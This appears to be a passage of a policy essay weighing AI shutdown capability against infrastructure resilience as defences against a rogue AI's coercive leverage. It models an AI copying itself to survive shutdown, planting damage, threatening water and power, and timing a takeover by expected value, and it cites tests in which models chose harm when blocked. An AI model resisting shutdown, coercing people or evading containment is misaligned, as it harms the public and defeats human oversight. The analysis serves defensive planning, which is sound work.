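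Leaders may hesitate to order a shutdown because of the harm it would cause, but doubt about whether the danger is real may matter as much. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June alert, although stopping it would have hurt nobody, presumably because they didn't think the danger was serious. Colonial, by contrast, stopped its pipeline on a suspicion.

Resilience can still help when leaders doubt that the danger is real, because it makes false alarms less harmful. In the earlier example of an AI that had copied itself, shutting down the national grid had a 0.7 chance of preventing a loss of 100 but caused a loss of 80, so it was worse than doing nothing even if leaders were certain of the danger. If preparation halved the loss from a shutdown to 40, ordering one would be better than doing nothing whenever leaders thought the danger was at least 57 percent likely to be real.

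It is much less certain whether preparation could halve the harm from a national shutdown. Manual operation removed most of the harm from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, but the outage lasted only hours, and the rest of the country was working normally. Nobody has tested similar measures for a deliberate shutdown lasting weeks. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but says no state has acted on their findings. Cold countries would also need a plan for losing natural gas in winter.

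Backups also have to be independent of the AI they replace. In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models, and the AI Kill Switch Act lists an earlier version as one possible replacement. An older model works as a backup when the newest model's safeguards are flawed. But if the newest model is misaligned, the previous one may be misaligned in the same way, or may run on machines that the newer model has tampered with.

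Even if preparation made a shutdown much less harmful, leaders might not become more willing to order it. They could expect blame for any harm it caused and little credit for averting a disaster. Participants in RAND's exercise asked for backups and impact estimates, which fits Gruetzemacher's argument, but they asked for many other things too, and their requests don't show that having backups would have made them more willing to act. RAND says it may repeat the exercise with a scenario in which the country has invested in protecting its infrastructure. Comparing the recommendations from the two exercises would be a small but fairly direct test of whether preparation makes people more willing to shut the AI down.

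The last step, that a credible order would deter an AI, is the weakest. The AI would have to know about the preparations, believe that they worked, and expect a better outcome from holding back. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may take large risks anyway. Similarly, in Saklakov's model, an AI will give up more to take over when people are more likely to switch it off. A more credible order should reduce what an AI can get by threatening people, but it could also give an AI capable of takeover a reason to attempt it sooner.

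Leaders could avoid some of these problems by giving the order in advance. Gruetzemacher suggests that operators might need instructions to shut down by default if they can't reach the people in charge. This would work like Schelling's time lock on a bank vault. For a national grid, the risk of a false alarm is probably too high, and Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutdowns on that scale. A standing order makes more sense for a single data centre whose customers can switch to another.

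## Which investment removes more leverage, and which threat is harder to neutralize

Leaders willing to order a shutdown still need an off switch that works and a country that can cope with the consequences. Few governments or companies will pay for everything at once, so they have to choose where to start. There are reasonable arguments for starting with either shutdown or infrastructure, but they depend on facts about the AI that could change within a few years.

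### The argument for shutdown first

This argument has three premises:

1. An AI that is off can make no new threats.
2. The most capable AI needs hardware that is concentrated and countable.
3. Hardening a few hundred data centres costs less than hardening all the infrastructure an AI might attack.

If they all hold, investing in reliable shutdown protects against every kind of threat, including kinds nobody has thought of, while backup pumps protect only the water supply.

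An AI can't make new threats while it is off, but harm it has already set up can still occur. Setting up that harm takes time and access, and switching the AI off early leaves it less of both. The AI also has to meet Schelling's condition that giving in prevents the harm, so it needs a way to call the damage off, such as a password or a regular signal, which investigators can look for. Searching helps only if they have enough time before the deadline.

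The hardware premise is true of training a leading model or serving it to millions of people. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide because it needs land, cooling, transformers and usually a grid connection. But an AI may need only one server to survive, and anyone can download some capable models. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes these models as harder to monitor and safeguard.

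However, a single surviving copy is much less dangerous than a data centre full of them. A data centre with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy. If the copies could split a job perfectly, work that took them an hour would take a lone copy about 17 months. To work faster, the lone copy would have to steal or rent more hardware, or persuade someone to provide it. Chip tracking and identity checks would slow this down even if nobody ever found the last copy.

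If there were 300 important data centres and 10,000 utilities, hardening each data centre could cost about 33 times as much as hardening each utility for the same total. Breakers, network cut-offs and trained staff are cheap compared with a data centre. But many of the data centres are abroad, and no country can install switches in all of them on its own.

An off switch can also be hard to use even if it is cheap to install. In RAND's European exercise, the government had publicly backed and funded the company whose model was causing the trouble, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset.

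### The argument for resilience first

The premises here are quite different:

1. The same measures protect against hostile states, criminals and storms.
2. They work without anyone detecting a rogue AI or proving what it did.
3. They are politically easier.

Suppose a utility spends $10 million on manual switches, spare pumps and offline backups, and expects them to prevent $6 million in losses from storms and ordinary cyberattacks. Their protection against AI then has to be worth only the remaining $4 million. An off switch for AI has few other uses, so its protection against AI has to be worth nearly its full cost.

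*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life, and thinks a country that absorbs them with little loss could eventually do better than one that developed advanced AI first. On this view, resilience would be useful even if no AI ever tried to coerce anyone.

Protection against ordinary failures only partly overlaps with protection against an AI, because identical spares help with breakdowns but do little against an AI. A utility that bought only the equipment it could justify as storm protection might have plenty of generators but no way to run its pumps without the control network.

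Resilience doesn't require anyone to know who is attacking. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that many of the officials and analysts in RAND's exercise thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI once it had spread widely, so they stressed building resilience before a crisis.

But operators will switch to manual operation only if they realise that their screens are wrong, and somebody has to decide when each stage of isolation begins. Stored water helps even if nobody notices a problem.

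Gruetzemacher describes resilience as "politically tractable and immediately actionable", unlike slowing AI development. Jackson adds that individuals, companies and local governments can contribute without waiting for national AI policy.

Hardly anyone opposes resilience, but that doesn't mean they will pay for it. Braham can't easily afford another operator, and CISA is ending free assessments. The American kill-switch bill, meanwhile, has support from members of both parties. Gruetzemacher also wants experts to list every way people could permanently lose control of AI, and engineers to block each one. That would take significant resources, and Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organisation could manage it.

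### Thousands of operators, and skills that fade

An AI, unlike a storm, can choose the weakest target. Suppose a country has ten large water utilities serving a million people each and 90 small ones serving 10,000 each. The table shows how many people an AI could threaten.

| | Attack on one utility | Attack on all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hardening | 1,000,000 | 10,900,000 |
| Harden half the utilities of each size | 1,000,000 | 5,450,000 |
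| Harden only the ten large ones | 10,000 | 900,000 |

Hardening half the utilities of each size does not reduce the threat from an AI that can attack only one, because it will pick an unprotected large one. Hardening the ten largest removes 99 percent of that threat, and 92 percent of the threat from an AI that can attack every utility. The number of operators is therefore less of a problem than it seems, as long as the largest are hardened first. Small towns would still be exposed, and an AI might get what it wants by threatening one of them if the government is unwilling to abandon 10,000 people.

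Operators also lose the skills they need. If 15 percent of a plant's staff leave each year, fewer than half of those who took part in a drill will still be there five years later. AI could speed this up by taking over the routine work from which people learn how the plant behaves. Gruetzemacher calls the extreme version "slow capture", in which people depend on AI across many sectors, lose the ability to do without it and gradually lose control.

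Water plant staff can forget how to set a chlorine dose by hand, so they need to repeat the drills, which makes manual operation a permanent expense. Shutdown has the same problem, since data centre staff can just as easily forget how to isolate the generators.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An AI might find flaws in infrastructure software faster than operators can fix them. What happened to PHP, the programming language behind around 70 percent of websites, suggests how serious this could be.

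When PHP ran out of memory at the wrong moment, it could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as complete. On some servers, an attacker could exploit this to run code with a single web request, without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer found the first signs of the problem in 2024. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. Work kept stalling because nobody knew of a practical attack, and the Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

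On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The fix came out 71 days later, on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attacks attempted to 17 October, four days before the fix. The security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that turning the old flaw into a working attack was at the edge of what human researchers could do, and that leading AI models had made it substantially easier.

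Then operators had to install the fix. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked which version of PHP live websites reported:

| Websites | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting company installs updates | 96% | 96% |
| Owner installs updates on a cloud server | 13% | 23% |

These are minimum figures, because some fixes don't change the version number. Of another 265,141 sites on older versions, 2.8 percent moved to a fixed version within two weeks. Many controllers in pumping stations and substations are probably more like these neglected websites than like those that hosting companies maintain.

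The attacks did less damage than people feared. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that about three weeks after the fix, attackers had made millions of attempts but had only a handful of confirmed break-ins. An attacker needs to know how a particular copy of PHP arranges its memory, which is hard to discover remotely without crashing it. This might be less of an obstacle for an AI that could patiently adapt the attack to each target.

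Some of the damage may also appear later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an attacker who used the flaw to enter a US government-affiliated network through its firewalls. The attacker took a stored password from the firewall management server, listed the network's users and tried passwords on every account. Stolen passwords can still work after the fix is installed, so an AI could collect them during a few bad weeks like these and use them months later to prepare a threat.

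Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Many didn't wait for the fix to work. According to ITPro, one of the sites was the Australian Signals Directorate's, which carried the agency's guidance. Unlike a website, a water plant that has followed the agency's advice on isolation can disconnect and keep pumping. Utilities that can do this don't have to fix every flaw before an attacker finds it.

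Owners of refrigeration systems in France made a similar choice. Attackers tampered with the systems in hundreds of supermarkets on 11 and 12 October. IPinfo found that the number of publicly reachable control panels of the affected brand in France fell from 1,324 to 131 in about a month, because owners took them offline rather than updating them.

Keeping up with fixes is getting harder. In October and November, the US government's database listed more than 17,000 new flaws a month, about four times the average for 2025. In the cases IPinfo studied, operators acted quickly only when somebody else did the work, when something would stop working if they missed a deadline, or after an attack. Governments could create the first two conditions by paying specialists to maintain small utilities' systems and by setting firm deadlines. But a company that could update thousands of water plants in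 two days would also be an excellent target for an AI trying to threaten them all.

### Why denial is closer to all or nothing

A shutdown fails if even one copy of the AI keeps running. The earlier example has 100 copies, and a shutdown has the same independent chance of stopping each one. If an uncontrolled AI would do people 100 units of harm, the leverage from denial is 100 times the chance that at least one copy survives.

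| Chance of stopping each copy | Chance of stopping all 100 | Leverage from denial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.6% | 99 |
| 99% | 37% | 63 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10 |

Getting from nothing to 95 percent would be a huge achievement, but it would remove almost no leverage. Most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points, which are probably the most expensive.

Partial hardening against punishment is much more useful. If an AI threatens to cut off a million people's water, protecting 950,000 of them removes at least 95 percent of the harm. But the AI can always threaten something else. If it can't disrupt the water supply, it might attack food distribution, hospital records or the banking system, or help somebody make a dangerous virus. Hand switches and islanded grids don't protect anyone from an engineered disease. For that, Gruetzemacher suggests monitoring the equipment used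 in bioengineering, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, propose better biological surveillance and early warning.

The contrast is less sharp if a surviving copy stays weak. A copy stuck on one server might cause people a loss of 5 rather than 100, so a shutdown that left only that copy would remove most of the problem. This depends on whether the copy can regain its strength.

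It also depends on infrastructure. Part of the cost of an uncontrolled AI is the damage it would do to power, water and other services, so resilience also reduces the leverage from denial. In case one of the leverage calculation, suppose such damage made up 30 of the 100 that people would lose to an uncontrolled AI. Halving that 30, along with the threatened harm and the shutdown cost, would bring leverage down to 54, the same level as with the improved off switch.

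Denial is the harder threat to neutralize once an AI has spread, because partial success achieves so little. Denial is the easier one while the AI is still on a few known machines, since a working breaker can then remove nearly all the leverage it gives the AI. The threat of punishment will probably never disappear completely, but people can reduce it steadily at any stage.

### Whether hardening one side pushes an AI to the other

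Ransomware groups began threatening to leak data soon after backups made locked files less valuable, though nobody has shown that backups were the reason. An AI might switch methods too. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one route to catastrophe reduces the risk from that route, but that people have to examine the other routes before judging the overall risk.

Suppose an AI has time either to spread copies of itself, which would give it leverage of 40, or to plant damage, which would give it 30. If better containment cuts the value of spreading to 10, the AI will plant damage instead, and its leverage will fall by 10 rather than 30. Cutting the value of planted damage to 10 as well removes another 20. When an AI can switch methods, it makes sense to reduce the value of whichever method gives it the most leverage until another gives it more. An AI with time for both would use both from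 the start, so containing one would not make it switch to the other.

There is some evidence that models look for harmful alternatives when they are stuck. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes tests in which researchers gave models goals and deliberately left no ethical way to achieve them. The models consistently chose to cause harm rather than fail, but generally preferred ethical options when those were available. The scenarios were artificial, but they suggest that blocking one harmful method won't necessarily make a model give up, and that leaving it a harmless way to get some of what it wants might help.

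Combining reliable shutdown with hardened utilities could also leave an AI with two bad options. Pape's preferred strategy in war is "hammer and anvil", in which an army that gathers in one place is exposed to bombing and one that scatters loses to ground troops. An AI that gathers computing power in a data centre is similarly exposed to shutdown. If it scatters across small machines, it runs more slowly and has to attack hardened utilities. This works only if attacking a hardened utility takes more computing power than scattered machines can supply, which nobody has measured.

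### Deterring an AI or provoking it

Gruetzemacher expects resilience to deter an AI, because it makes a takeover harder to plan and less certain to succeed. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence works only on an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a capable AI outside human control is unlikely to respond this way.

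That objection is more convincing against threats to punish the AI than against hardening. An AI that doesn't care about sanctions or retaliation may still care whether its plan will work. If it can see that the hospitals would keep running after a power cut, it has less reason to threaten one.

The timing is more worrying, because hardening takes years and an AI that sees it coming may act before the work is finished. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at -40, and doing nothing at zero. Its chance of success is 30 percent now. As the AI gets more capable, that chance will rise to 50 percent if people do nothing, but fall to 10 percent if they finish a hardening programme.

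| When it acts | Chance of success | Expected value to the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 30% | 2 |
| Later, without hardening | 50% | 30 |
| Later, after hardening | 10% | −26 |

The AI waits if there is no hardening programme, but acts now if people announce one. The programme can still leave people better off, because they would face a 30 percent chance of a takeover instead of a 50 percent chance. They would be worse off only if there was more than a 40 percent chance that they would have caught the AI while it waited. If the AI's present chance of success were 25 percent rather than 30, acting now would be worth −5 to it, and the programme would deter it altogether.

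People can make early action by an AI less attractive by doing the quickest work first and publicising defences once they are in place. This keeps most of the benefit of letting an AI know about backups. This approach is harder for measures that need a public law or years of construction.

Off switches are probably more provocative than backup pumps. Saklakov describes people and a misaligned AI as being in a kind of security dilemma, in which each side has a reason to move first, and a better switch strengthens the AI's reason. Backup pumps don't threaten the AI directly, although people who have them may be more willing to use the switch.

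### Whether punishment by an AI would be conventional or nuclear

Pape found that punishment rarely works. If that applied to AI, it would favour investing in reliable shutdown. Targets in a bad military position didn't concede more when their civilians were exposed to greater harm. By analogy, an AI would gain little by threatening the water supply, whether or not it had convinced people that shutdown was hopeless.

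But Pape also argued that the target of coercion usually has an advantage, because it is defending something it already has, and people will bear more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. If an AI asks only to be left running, people may lose that advantage, since they are the ones who have to change the status quo. They would keep the advantage if they already regarded an AI outside their control as a loss.

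Cases since 1991 provide little further evidence that punishment works. Pape considers Kosovo in 1999 the one case in a century where hurting civilians may have worked. NATO bombing killed about 500 Serbian civilians, few by historical standards, and he thinks the threat of a ground invasion better explains why Serbia's leader gave in.

Cyberattacks have also disappointed as strategic weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have mostly confined them to tactical uses. He expects AI to change all three, though not equally, so their past weakness is limited evidence about what an AI could threaten.

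Pape's nuclear exception depends on harm that is enormous and leaves no time to adapt. An AI that threatens one region's pumps doesn't meet those conditions, but one that could cut off power and water across a continent for months might, especially if nobody outside the affected area could help.

If utilities can run by hand or in isolation, people have time to adapt to an attack on them, as they did to conventional bombing, but if utilities fail together and can't restart, the threat is more like a nuclear one. This is a good reason to invest in resilience even if Pape is right about most punishment. An engineered disease could still resemble a nuclear threat however well the utilities prepared.

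According to War on the Rocks, critics found Pape's categories too mechanistic, and an AI's threats might not fit neatly into them. For example, cutting off a country's telephone network would hurt people and make it harder for them to coordinate shutting down the AI. Independent communications would be a good early investment because they reduce both kinds of leverage.

### Which investment wins under which conditions

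The leverage formula can compare the two investments under different conditions. The numbers below are invented, and both investments cost the same.

An uncontrolled AI would cause people a loss of 100, and it threatens harm of 60. If it survives a shutdown attempt, it has an 80 percent chance of carrying out the threat. The attempt has a 60 percent chance of working if the AI is concentrated in known data centres and 20 percent if it has spread. Any pre-planted harm has a 60 percent chance of occurring after a successful shutdown. Shutting down the AI causes a loss of 50 where people depend heavily on it and 10 where they don't.

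Investing in resilience halves the threatened harm and the shutdown cost. Investing in shutdown halves its chance of failure while the AI is concentrated, but reduces it by only a tenth once the AI has spread, because a better switch in a data centre can't shut down copies elsewhere.

| Where the AI runs | Pre-planted harm | Dependence | Leverage removed by shutdown | Leverage removed by resilience | Better investment |
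| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated | No | Low | 30 | 15 | Shutdown |
| Concentrated | No | High | 30 | 35 | Resilience, narrowly |
| Concentrated | Yes | Low | 22 | 25 | Resilience, narrowly |
| Concentrated | Yes | High | 22 | 45 | Resilience |
| Spread | No | Low | 12 | 24 | Resilience |
| Spread | No | High | 12 | 44 | Resilience |
| Spread | Yes | Low | 9 | 28 | Resilience |
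| Spread | Yes | High | 9 | 48 | Resilience |

Resilience removes more leverage than shutdown in seven of the eight rows, but that count overstates its advantage. Two of the seven margins are so narrow that a small change in the numbers could reverse them. The results in the four "spread" rows also assume that containment is difficult. If people could halve the chance of failure there too, shutdown would remove 59 without pre-planted harm and 45 with it, and would remove more than resilience in three of those four rows.

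Shutdown works best while an AI runs in only a few places, has planted nothing, and is easy to do without. Any of these conditions can end without people noticing. Resilience takes longer to build, but it stays useful after those conditions end.
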